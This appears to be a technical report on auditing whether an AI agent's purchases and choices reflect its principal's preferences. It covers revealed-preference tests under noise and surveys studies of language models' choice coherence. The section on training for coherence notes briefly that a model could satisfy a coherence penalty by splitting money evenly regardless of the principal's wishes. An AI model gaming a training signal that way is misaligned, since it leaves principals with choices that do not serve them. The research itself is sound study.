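The test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the purchases that the two parties intended satisfy GARP, so the nearest GARP-consistent purchases can't be further from the observed ones than the intended purchases are.

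But the result depends heavily on the standard deviation of the errors. At 40 cents the total is 11.1, and the auditor would reject a shared preference. Cherchye and colleagues object that all three published tests require the analyst to know or guess the standard deviation. For an AI agent, the auditor can measure it, but has to include every source of noise. If both parties' errors had the 48-cent standard deviation from the wording exercise, the total would be 7.8 and they would pass. With the 30 cents from a single wording, the total would be 19.8 and they would fail.

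Krishnamurthy builds a similar detector for radars and bounds its false-alarm rate. He notes that one can treat the noisy response as a stated preference with a true preference underlying it. This interpretation suits an AI agent because the log usually records its purchase exactly, and the error is in the choice itself.

Averaging repeated answers before the test reduces the noise. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) cites a result by Allen and colleagues that the standard revealed preference conditions apply to average purchases, given a weak condition on average spending. Averaging one answer to each of 25 different wordings cuts the standard deviation from 48 cents to about 10. Averaging 25 answers to the same wording cuts it only to 38 cents, because every answer has the same wording effect.

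### Testing choice frequencies

In a random utility model, the chooser draws a preference from a fixed distribution each time it faces a problem, then picks the best option under that preference. The auditor tests how often the chooser picks each option, and no single choice can fail the test.

In the example of the two $10 budgets, no single preference leads someone to buy more than 3⅓ pounds of coffee when coffee costs $2 and tea $1, and also more than 3⅓ pounds of tea when the prices are swapped. The shares of draws that lead to these two choices therefore can't add up to more than 100%. If an agent makes the first choice 70% of the time and the second 50%, no distribution of preferences fits. But the auditor needs enough repeats to be sure. With 100 repeats of each budget, the excess of 20 points is about three standard errors, but with 20 repeats it is only 1.3. Kitamura and Stoye published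 a general version of this test in 2018 for data on whole populations.

Under a random utility model, adding an option to a list can never make the chooser more likely to pick one that was already there. This is especially easy to check. If an agent picks the daytime flight over the overnight one 40% of the time, and adding a non-stop flight raises this to 55%, the agent doesn't fit any random utility model.

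Passing is weak evidence of coherence. Someone who chose uniformly at random from the two budgets would make each critical choice a third of the time and pass easily. Cherchye and colleagues show that all their random consumers fit a random utility model. They imagine a household in which Ann always buys two units of cereal and one of milk, Bob always does the reverse, and a coin toss decides who goes shopping.

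The random utility model is even less suitable for testing agreement. If a principal and an agent each have a stable preference, and the auditor pools equal numbers of their choices on every budget, the combined frequencies always fit the model, because half the draws come from the principal's preference and half from the agent's. The pooled test therefore cannot detect that the two preferences differ.

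### Shuffling who chose what

A permutation test can compare the two parties by shuffling the labels "principal" and "agent". If both choose in the same way, the labels are arbitrary, so the real assignment should look like any shuffled one.

The test statistic has to depend on who made each choice, which rules out the combined efficiency index, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the pooled list of purchases. A natural candidate is the gap between the lower of the two separate indices and the combined index. Castillo and Freer use this gap to decide whether two people are revealed different. The auditor calculates the gap under the true labels, shuffles the labels thousands of times, recalculates the separate indices each time, and finds the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large.

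The manager and her first agent each scored 1 separately, but their combined choices scored 0.8, a gap of 0.2. Since they faced the same two budgets, the auditor can swap the labels within each budget, which gives four assignments. The gap is 0.2 if the auditor swaps neither pair of labels or both, and zero if the auditor swaps only one. The p-value is therefore 50%, although the two parties clearly disagree. The auditor needs at least six shared budgets to reach the 5% level, because swapping every label leaves the gap unchanged, which makes the smallest possible p-value 2/64 with six budgets.

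If the manager and the agent face different budgets, the auditor has to assign the budgets at random. Suppose the manager's choices all date from a year when coffee was expensive, and the agent's from a year when it was cheap. Within each year the budgets hardly cross, so both separate indices are high. Shuffling mixes the years, so ordinary mistakes show up as violations and lower the separate indices. The real gap then looks unusually large even if the agent is a perfect copy of the manager.

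Castillo and Freer use a tolerance rather than a p-value, and they set it from data on Berkeley students who had each made 50 choices. For each student, they drew 100 samples of 25 choices and measured how much further the index fell when all 50 were included. A tolerance equal to the median drop reduced the 131 preference types in their Dutch data to 90, and a tolerance equal to the 95th percentile reduced them to 35. Much of the apparent variety therefore depends on how much noise the researcher allows for.

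This is the published method closest to a test of common preferences with noise, and it is a better starting point than label shuffling. If the principal is willing to make 50 choices, an auditor could improve the method by using them to set the tolerance. If the tolerance is the 95th percentile, an agent that copied both her preferences and her mistakes should then rarely fail the test.

### When the human is noisier than the agent

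Label shuffling tests whether the parties choose in the same way, mistakes included. This is the wrong hypothesis to test when an erratic human delegates to a very steady agent, because the auditor can find a difference in preferences where none exists or miss a real one.

First, the principal's noise can hide a real disagreement. Suppose the manager likes to spend half her money on each drink, but makes two mistakes, buying (4, 2) when coffee costs $2 and (2, 4) when tea does. Her index is 0.8. Her agent always spends only 20% on coffee, so it buys (1, 8) and (2, 4), and its index is 1. The combined index is also 0.8, so the gap is zero and the agent passes with a p-value of 100%. Castillo and Freer's comparison uses the same gap, so it would miss the disagreement too.

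Noise can also make a test show a disagreement where there is none. Suppose a principal and her agent both prefer the daytime flight to the overnight one. In 50 choices each, the agent picks it every time and she picks it 40 times. If the auditor uses the difference in frequency as the statistic, only about one shuffle in 840 gives a difference this large. The test rejects decisively, even though the two differ only in how often they make mistakes.

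*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) deals with the same problem in experiments that compare people's choices with the values they put on the options. One method may be noisier than the other, so the results can differ even if preferences are stable. The paper works out which combinations of results stable preferences could produce if the noise is symmetric (equally likely to push in either direction). The results of many studies fall within that range, so they don't prove that preferences changed.

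If the noise is symmetric, it can pull how often a chooser picks one of two flights towards 50% but not past it. A principal who picks a flight 80% of the time can therefore share a preference with an agent that picks it 100% of the time, but not with one that picks it 30% of the time. The auditor should check whether both parties pick the same flight more than half the time, and whether chance alone could explain either majority. The auditor also has to balance the order of the options, because a habit of picking the first one isn't symmetric noise.

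For budgets, the auditor can reuse the test for rational choice with errors, dividing each change by that party's own standard deviation. If the standard deviation is $1 for the manager and 20 cents for the agent, the smallest scaled change that reconciles their four original purchases is still to move hers by $1.33. The total is 1.8, far below the cutoff of 9.49. Her choices are too noisy for the auditor to conclude anything from those four purchases, so the auditor needs more.

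### Many audits and repeated answers

A company might audit one agent on behalf of 200 customers. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, about ten customers' tests will fail even if the agent serves everyone perfectly. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a customer's test counts as a failure only if its p-value is 0.00025 or less. A permutation test needs at least 4,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

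The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and usually more useful for deciding which customers' cases to investigate. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the cases it flags. For a 10% limit, the auditor sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a threshold of 0.0005, the second with 0.001, the third with 0.0015, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, then flags that case and every case before it.

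When random behaviour is the null hypothesis, a false positive is a random chooser who looks rational. Among 494 shoppers who chose at random, about five would be classed as rational at the 1% level. Cherchye and colleagues' 10% is about 49 shoppers, so chance can't explain most of them, but it may well explain a few. An auditor who tries several indices, wordings or model versions on one agent and reports the most favourable result also risks a false positive, so it is best to choose the main test in advance.

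Repeated answers from one agent are often not independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the wording exercise, answers to the same version had a correlation of about 0.6 because they shared a wording effect. The 80 answers therefore measured average spending about as precisely as 28 independent ones would. Adding new wordings would improve precision far more than repeating the existing ones, since asking each version 20 times instead of four would produce 400 answers but only the precision of 32 independent ones.

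Permutation tests have the same weakness, because they assume that every shuffle is equally likely. That assumption fails if an agent answers 50 questions in one conversation and bases each answer on the last. If the auditor can't start a new session for each question, they can shuffle whole sessions, keeping each session's answers together. With five sessions from each party, there are 252 ways to assign the labels, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.8%. With only one session from each, the auditor can't run the test, however many questions the sessions contain.

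## Whether language models choose coherently enough to be tested

Comparing an agent's preferences with its principal's makes sense only if the agent's preferences are reasonably stable. Since 2023, researchers have tested the stability of dozens of language models' preferences. Scores ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked and how they asked it.

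### High scores on simple budget problems

The earliest of these experiments, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at random prices. There were four pairs of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. With 100 runs for each pair, the model made 10,000 decisions.

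Depending on the version, 81 to 95 of the 100 runs satisfied GARP exactly. The average efficiency index was between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for Americans who did the same tasks.

The researchers then wrote the prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", which left every budget the same. The model's average index fell to 0.698 for sharing money with a stranger, and to about 0.9 in the other three versions. When the model had to pick from 11 listed points on each budget line, its averages were between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores also fell in some versions, but by less.

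In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with two large models and two much smaller ones, again with 25 decisions per run and 100 runs. Each cell gives the average index for risk, then for sharing.

| Model | One question at a time | All 25 in one prompt | Choice from 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 0.999, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.996 |
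| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.841, 0.756 | 0.853, 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.739, 0.889 | 0.902, 0.916 |

Lists still lowered the small models' scores, but no longer lowered those of the large models. An operator who switches to a smaller model to save money therefore needs a new audit.

These scores may also overstate how consistently the models choose. Even when Wang and colleagues asked one question at a time, the earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, so a model could refer to its earlier choices and repeat them. An agent that handles each purchase in a new session does not have that record.

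### When a simple rule earns a perfect score

Suppose an agent always spends half its money on coffee and half on tea. Its efficiency index will be 1 whatever the prices, because this rule maximises the amount of coffee multiplied by the amount of tea.

The agent would also score 1 if it always bought equal quantities of both drinks or always spent everything on coffee, and it can follow any of these rules without knowing what coffee is.

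GPT-3.5's choices had some of this symmetry. The researchers estimated how much weight it gave the better outcome in the risk version and the first good in the other three. All four estimates were between 0.501 and 0.512, where 0.5 means equal weight, so it valued itself and a stranger about equally, and likewise meat and tomatoes. The human estimates ranged from 0.513 to 0.735. In a separate set of games, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o consistently gave a stranger $50 out of $100 and DeepSeek consistently put half of its money into a shared pot.

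To show that GPT-3.5 wasn't just choosing from one corner of the budget line, the researchers checked that it bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. It nearly always did, but so would an agent that splits its money evenly, because half the money buys less at a higher price. The estimated utility functions are better evidence against a strict even split, because they imply that GPT-3.5 moved money towards the cheaper good.

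The researchers suspect that simple rules also caused the low scores. Phrases like "50-50 split" and "all or nothing" are common in the text that models learn from, so a model may fall back on these rules on unfamiliar questions. This can only be part of the explanation, because a model that applied either rule consistently to the same goods would have scored 1. To score badly, it has to apply the rules erratically. For example, an agent that spends all its money on coffee when coffee costs $2, and all of it on tea when tea costs $2, scores 0.5.

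GARP cannot distinguish a rule from a preference, because it tests only the choices. The difference matters to the principal, since a preference should depend on the goods and a rule may depend on how the page lists them. An auditor can check this by listing coffee as two items, light roast and dark roast, at the same price. An agent that splits its money evenly among the listed items will then spend two-thirds on coffee instead of half. The auditor can also replace tea with something the office has no use for. If the agent still spends half the money on it, its perfect index is very weak evidence that its choices reflect a preference.

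Andrews notes that the GPT-3.5 experiment used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and suggests that GARP may be a more demanding test in richer settings. But adding goods alone weakens the test. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, with a fixed number of budgets, random choices become almost certain to satisfy GARP as the number of goods grows. This is because random spending on hundreds of goods averages out to a nearly even split, which is coherent. An auditor who adds goods therefore has to add budgets too, and simulate the test's power again.

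### Order and irrelevant options

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models in June 2026, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and seven models with public weights. The models chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation (how much the return varies). They had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The seven models with public weights each answered 7,786 two-option prompts.

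All 12 models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available. Cycles among three portfolios were rare. In 11 of the models, at least 95.7% of the relevant trios were consistent, and in Claude 4.5 Haiku, 85.7% were.

The models did much worse at ignoring features that should not matter. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the 12 models nearly always picked the same letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this is harmless when the options are the same, but it could decide the choice between two options of nearly equal value. They removed the effect from their cycle test by showing each pair in both orders and averaging. This is a sensible way to find a model's underlying ranking, but an agent in use sees each list in only one order.

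They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which should leave the odds between the original two unchanged. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. By Buchanan and Foster's formula, a score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, enough to turn a 50/50 choice into 94/6. The rankings were fairly stable, so the problem arises mainly when two options are close. For an AI travel agent, one terrible flight in the search results could determine which of two good flights it books.

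Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weaker models in Wang and colleagues' budget tasks, had the best score on this index, 0.920. It probably did well because its preferences were so weak. The index measures changes in the odds, and Llama's odds barely changed. Its choices were about 40 times less sensitive to differences in value than those of Gemma 4, which had the worst score. A model that tossed a coin every time would score a perfect 1, so the auditor needs to report how decisive the agent is alongside any index of this kind.

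### Prices, lotteries and moral questions

Many agents estimate what an option is worth to the user before they choose. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotels. They also obtained each model's estimate of the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one option for another. That payment should equal the difference between the two options' values, but the researchers found "large persistent inconsistencies" and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the judgments.

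Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay $300 for a daytime flight and $220 for an overnight one, but only $40 to switch from the overnight flight to the daytime one. If the daytime flight costs $60 more, an agent relying on the first two estimates will book it, because they differ by $80. An agent relying on the third will book the overnight flight, so the traveller's flight depends on how a programmer phrased the question.

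Such values can be hard to infer from choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B also had some bias towards it, while GPT-4o had little or none. The estimates also failed when a model's persona included an instruction to make the most budget-friendly choice, because the model followed it so strictly. An agent that always chooses the cheapest room is coherent, but its choices can't be used to estimate how much it values a view.

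For risky choices, *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak and colleagues, 2026) tests the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to derive expected utility:

- Completeness: the chooser can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if it ranks L above M and M above N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
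- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which it prefers.

Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations, but substantially fewer when models did additional reasoning before answering. An auditor should therefore test the agent with its normal reasoning setting. Buchanan and Foster's single-letter answers measure a model's preferences before it reasons, which may not match what a deployed agent does.

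Moral questions have produced the weakest results. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) asked 39 models to rate their agreement, from 0 to 5, with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Each model first rated the statements once without constraints, then chose from 160 menus, each with 100 sets of ratings that satisfied a budget constraint. In the simplest menus, the ratings had to total 12 with one statement counted twice, so agreeing more with one statement meant agreeing less with others.

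Seror compared each model's efficiency index with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same menus. Only two models, versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, beat random choice at the 1% level, and another five beat it at the 5% level. If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 5% level, so seven is more than chance would explain. But several models picked "Option 1" throughout, and one Mistral model added a note calling its answer "just a random selection".

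The lowest index among the seven models that passed was 0.333. Seror warns that such scores probably understate coherence, because the 100 options may not have included the answer a model would have preferred. However, a habit of choosing moderate answers might explain much of the apparent moral consistency, since the seven models' ideal ratings, estimated from fitted utility functions, were all between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. When Llama 3.2 1B could answer freely, it rated every statement 0, yet its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8.

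Newer models choose more coherently, but not reliably. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas, which varied in severity and in the order of the options. In 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set, the choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. The model also followed its ranking decisively in only eight of them, choosing the higher-ranked principle in each pair with a probability of at least 90%. GPT-5.2 did best, fitting a single ranking in ten of its 12 sets and doing so decisively in six.

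### Why the results differ

Familiarity probably explains part of why models choose more consistently with budgets than in moral dilemmas. Economists have published many experiments in which people divide points between two goods, and GPT-3.5 did best with a price format that many of those experiments used. A model may have learned from these publications what a sensible answer looks like. It has fewer patterns to copy when 100 sets of moral ratings appear in random order.

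A budget problem also gives the model all the relevant quantities as numbers, and the model can use the same short calculation every time. To value a hotel for a particular guest, the model has to turn a verbal description into a number, and it may do so differently when the question changes.

The experiments also use different standards. Seror's moral test measures whether a model is more consistent than a random chooser, and the November study tests whether its usual choices form a ranking. Neither requires the near-perfect consistency of the budget experiments, so the moral results would look even worse by that standard.

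The evidence on role prompts conflicts. Andrews cites a 2025 paper in which Wen found that professional roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Wang and colleagues tried 14 personas, including occupations, on their four models and found no significant effect on the efficiency index. In the separate games, however, the personas changed the models' choices in 36% of the comparisons. A role can alter an agent's preferences without making them incoherent, which is a good reason to keep the role fixed during a test.

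### The dispute over models' values

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim about stable preferences, that language models have "coherent, emergent value systems". Mazeika and colleagues drew this conclusion after asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitting a utility to each outcome. In Andrews's summary, larger models largely satisfied the expected utility axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals.

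*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated this kind of exercise with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes concerned religion, animals, countries and policy. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of its other choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. This is strong evidence that the models answered such questions consistently.

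Accurate prediction on held-out questions is weaker evidence of stable values, because those questions came from the same procedure as the ones used for fitting. Prediction is also easy when two outcomes are far apart in the ranking, so a high average can hide unstable choices between close alternatives. One paper describes a "utility-behavior gap" in its subtitle and preferences that failed to become incentives in its title. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) probes models' preferences by varying the parameters of the questions. Andrews describes the outcome as substantial residual incoherence, and considers the strength of Mazeika and colleagues' finding contested.

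Both sides could be right, since a model can have a stable ranking within one format and a different one in another. The sceptics' evidence matters more for an audit, because a principal will describe her problems in her own words, and a ranking that holds only for one questionnaire won't predict how the agent handles those problems.

### Training models to be coherent

Andrews proposes using coherence tests in training as well as evaluation. A program would generate budget problems, collect the model's choices, and penalise it by 1 minus the efficiency index. Each problem would appear in several wordings, and the model would incur a penalty if its choice changed with the wording. A second model could look for new problems likely to expose violations. Andrews describes similar penalties for inconsistent probabilities and for choices under uncertainty.

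This could plausibly reduce the wording effects that lowered GPT-3.5's scores. But a model could bring the budget penalty to zero by always splitting its money evenly, whatever the principal wanted. Andrews stresses that coherence isn't enough for good behaviour, since a coherent model could have terrible beliefs and terrible goals. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals.

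*GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses GARP in training for a different purpose, to improve predictions of what consumers will buy. Aguiar and Kashaev generated artificial shoppers with 50 purchases each, accepting a purchase only if it did not violate GARP when combined with the earlier ones. They then fine-tuned a forecasting model on 40,000 of these shoppers. Andrews reports that this substantially improved the model's predictions. This result does not show that training on coherent data makes a language model's own choices coherent.

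Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a particular preference. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one to be almost indifferent to risk and the other to be clearly averse to it. The utility function they used is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. The targets for β were 0.0001 and 0.0045. On problems outside the training set, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both copies always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and at least 95.8% of the relevant trios were consistent.

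Suppose a client has to choose between a portfolio with an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another with 12% and 40%. At the target values of β, the risk-averse copy values them at 5.9 and 4.2, so it favours the safer one. The other copy values them at 8.0 and 11.8, so it favours the riskier one. Both copies would do well on a test of coherence, but only the risk-averse copy would suit a cautious client.

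## Scoring an agent on new choices

The most practical way to test whether an agent suits a client is for the auditor to split the record of her choices in two, show the agent one part, have it choose in the problems from the other part, and compare its choices with hers. This method scores every choice, whereas admissible sets from GARP can only rule out some purchases. It works as well for flights and insurance plans as for coffee and tea.

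### Simulated principals

An auditor who invents the principal knows exactly what she wants, so there is no doubt about which choices are mistakes. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, propose a procedure of this kind, which they call Simulate-Recommend-Evaluate:

1. Pick a utility function and calculate what someone with that function would buy from a series of budgets.
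2. Show the model those purchases, but not the utility function, and ask it to recommend purchases from new budgets.
3. Compare the recommendations with the best purchases according to the utility function.

They applied it to customers who each had $100 to divide between two risky assets. Asset A pays $1 a unit in one outcome, asset B pays $1 a unit in the other, and the outcomes are equally likely. The customers followed a theory of disappointment aversion by the economist Faruk Gul, in which people can give extra weight to the worse outcome. The utility of a portfolio is

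U = w × u(better payout) + (1 − w) × u(worse payout),

where w = 1/(2 + β) and u(z) = (z^(1 − ρ) − 1)/(1 − ρ).

The parameter ρ measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra money loses its value to the customer. The parameter β measures disappointment aversion. At β = 0 both outcomes have a weight of one half, which is ordinary expected utility. The better outcome's weight falls to 34% at β = 0.9 and rises to 91% at β = −0.9.

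Kim and colleagues simulated customers using a grid of values, with β between −0.9 and 0.9 and ρ between 0.2 and 0.95. The median person in an earlier experiment had a β of about 0.12 and a ρ of about 0.45, well inside this range. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. They gave each model 0, 1, 5, 25 or 125 of a customer's past choices and asked for recommendations on 25 new budgets, repeating each request 30 times in separate sessions.

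Suppose asset A costs $4 and asset B costs $2, and the customer has β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.45. Her best purchase is 8.7 units of A and 32.7 of B. An agent that has learned her risk aversion perfectly but assumes that β is zero will buy 7.5 and 35.0 instead. Three of the measures in the experiment describe this mistake differently:

- The distance between the two bundles is 7.6% of the size of the best one.
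- The utility loss is 0.15% of the utility of the best purchase.
- The recovered parameters are the values of β and ρ that best fit the agent's recommendations. Here the agent gets ρ exactly right and misses β entirely.

A percentage of utility is hard to interpret, because adding a constant to the utility function changes the percentage without changing any choice. A clearer measure is how much of her budget the customer could lose and still be as well off as she is with the agent's purchase. Here, that is 22 cents out of $100. But a customer with β = 0.9 and the same ρ would want 16.0 units of A and 18.0 of B, and for her the same purchase is as bad as losing about $10.50. The harm from failing to learn disappointment aversion therefore varies widely between customers, which is a good reason to follow Kim and colleagues' advice and report results for the whole grid, including the worst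 regions, instead of an average.

### What the models learned

Given no past choices, GPT-5 recommended whatever maximised the expected return, as if every customer were indifferent to risk. For the customer with β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.45, five past choices brought the average distance below 5%. Another 120 choices did not reduce it further, and the same was true across most of the grid.

The recovered parameters help explain why. As the history grew, the estimates of this customer's ρ moved towards the true value, but estimates of β stayed near zero. Across the grid, GPT-5's estimates of ρ improved mainly for the more risk-averse customers, and its estimates of β barely improved except when β was 0.9.

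Some of GPT-5's recommendations were much worse than a slightly wrong parameter would produce. One customer had bought almost nothing but asset A when A was far cheaper than B. With only that choice to learn from, GPT-5 recommended putting nearly everything into A even when A was more expensive. For a customer with β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, a sample of its recommendations after 25 choices was roughly the mirror image of what she wanted. After 125 choices, it recommended about equal amounts of both assets. When A costs $4 and B costs $2, she would want 2.3 units of A and 45.4 of B, so buying equal amounts is as bad for her as losing nearly $18 of her $100.

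Claude learned the most from longer histories. Its recommendations improved for most types of customer, and it recovered both parameters. Gemini improved mainly for customers with high disappointment aversion. Kim and colleagues measured learning by how much each model's error fell between 5 and 125 choices. A model that is already accurate after five choices has little room to improve, so the comparison doesn't prove that Claude's recommendations were the closest to what customers wanted.

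### Comparing the agent with a simple method

Kim and colleagues gave the same histories to three standard machine-learning methods. The simplest, nearest neighbours, finds the past budgets with the most similar prices and averages what the customer bought then. The other two are random forests, which average many decision trees, and support vector regression, which fits a smooth curve.

All three simple methods improved across nearly the whole grid. For most customers, support vector regression's utility loss after 125 choices was less than a twentieth of its loss after five. The methods also recovered both parameters for most customers. This shows that the histories contained enough information to learn disappointment aversion, so GPT-5's failure was due to the model, not the data.

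For some customers with β = −0.9, support vector regression's error in recovering β was up to 11 times larger after 125 choices than after five. Kim and colleagues attribute this to β being hard to identify from these customers' choices. It is probably hard to identify because they put nearly all their money into the cheaper asset, as they would with many other values of β.

The simulated customers never made mistakes, which makes learning easier. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) ran a similar comparison on seven datasets of human choices, mostly from surveys, about things like transport, cars, beer and credit cards. In one approach, the language model Qwen3-32B read a person's past choices and predicted the next ones directly. In the other, it only made a first guess at the person's trade-offs, such as how much they would pay to save an hour of travel, and a statistical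 model updated the guess after each choice. The second approach was up to 18 percentage points more accurate and never significantly worse.

Qwen3-32B is a small model and ran with reasoning switched off, so a stronger agent might do better without help. Even so, an auditor should fit a simple model to the principal's choices whenever there are enough of them. If the fitted model predicts her choices better than the agent does, the agent is not making full use of information it already has.

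### Human principals

Nobody knows a real person's utility function, so an agent has to be scored against her own later choices, whether or not they are good for her. Ellis and Huang scored their agents this way. After the 267 participants had chosen from 13 pairs of lotteries and written their instructions, they chose from 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted those new choices, once from the participant's past choices and once from the instructions. The match rate is the share of new pairs where the model picked the same lottery as the participant.

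Participants had a reason to write good instructions because a lottery Claude picked for them could determine their bonus. They didn't know their later choices would also be used to score Claude, so they had no reason to make those choices fit their instructions.

Each set of 13 pairs contained two easy pairs, in which one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher expected value, and five harder ones. The other six tested for known departures from expected utility. In one example, people choose between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, then between a 25% chance of the first prize and a 20% chance of the larger one. The second pair divides both chances by four, so someone who maximises expected utility should go for the same prize both times, but many people switch.

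| Basis for the prediction | New choices matched |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| Two past choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 past choices | 73% |
| All 13 past choices | 74% |
| An expected utility model fitted to the 13 past choices | 75% |

The utility model's small lead over Claude isn't statistically significant, so Claude used past choices about as well as a standard method did. This differs from the result of Kim and colleagues' experiment.

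Two past choices predicted as well as the written instructions only when they came from the harder questions or the tests of expected utility. Two easy choices were not enough, because nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way. A principal with time for only a few questions should therefore answer ones that people disagree on.

The instructions did worse mainly because people left things out. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' own averaged 239. Claude's predicted later choices about as well as the earlier choices did. An agent could therefore draft instructions from a principal's past choices and ask her to correct them, though Ellis and Huang did not test this. Whether this works may also depend on the model, since GPT-5.4's descriptions did no better than the participants' own.

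People also differ in how well they can instruct an agent, an ability that *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) calls "machine fluency". In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the match rate was higher with past choices for 46% of participants, higher with instructions for 28%, and tied for the rest. Each additional departure from expected utility in a participant's choices reduced the match rate by 4.1 points when Claude used instructions and by 2.6 points when it used past choices. The drop may be larger with instructions because such preferences take more words to describe.

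Participants also had to decide whether an agent should use their past choices or their instructions. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the source that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly better than chance. This is partly because the test had only 13 questions. One or two answers often decided which source did better, so even a participant who knew which was more reliable in the long run would sometimes have been wrong. Still, a principal should test both sources rather than trust her intuition about which works better for her.

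Most deployed agents have both instructions and some history. When the two implied different choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. An auditor should therefore give the agent the same mix of information it will have when deployed.

### How good is a match rate of 74%?

Claude matched 65% of participants' choices without knowing anything about them, and adding their past choices raised the match rate by only nine points, to 74%. The 65% baseline depends on the questions. If an audit used only questions with easily guessed answers, an agent could score nearly 100% without any information about its principal.

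The auditor can measure the floor by running the agent without the principal's record, or with a stranger's record instead. If the score hardly changes, the agent may be choosing for the average customer rather than for the principal. Arcanjo and colleagues found that general knowledge about people helps a model considerably. On most of their data sets, a first guess based only on a description of the task was almost as useful as one that also used details about the person.

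Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They used GPT-4.1 to imitate individual Americans, based on each person's answers to 500 questions, and compared these "digital twins" with the real people in 19 new studies. The twins were 74.8% accurate, where accuracy is 100% minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. But random answers scored 62.9%, and twins given only 14 demographic facts did about as well as those given the full record.

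The extra detail did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and people's own, so it helped distinguish one person from another. An auditor of an agent with many customers could report this correlation alongside the match rate, because an agent that treats everyone alike will have a low correlation even if its match rate is high.

A score also has a ceiling, because people contradict themselves. When people from the same panel repeated an earlier set of questions, their two sets of answers were 81.7% consistent by Peng and colleagues' measure. Random answers scored 62.9%, so the twins' 74.8% covered 63% of the distance from random answers to the ceiling. Dividing 74.8 by 81.7 gives a more flattering 92%, because it ignores the score that random answers get. Both comparisons are rough, because the repeated questions were not the ones in the new studies.

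For choices between two options, the rate at which a person repeats her own answers is not quite the ceiling. Suppose the principal picks the option she prefers 85% of the time. If she answers a question twice, her answers agree with a probability of 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. But an agent that always picks the option she prefers will match 85% of her choices. An agent that makes mistakes as often as she does will match only 74.5%, even though it has the same preferences. If her repeated answers agree a share r of the time, the best possible match rate is at most

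(1 + √(2r − 1))/2.

An agent with a match rate above r is therefore not necessarily cheating or lucky. It may just be steadier than the principal.

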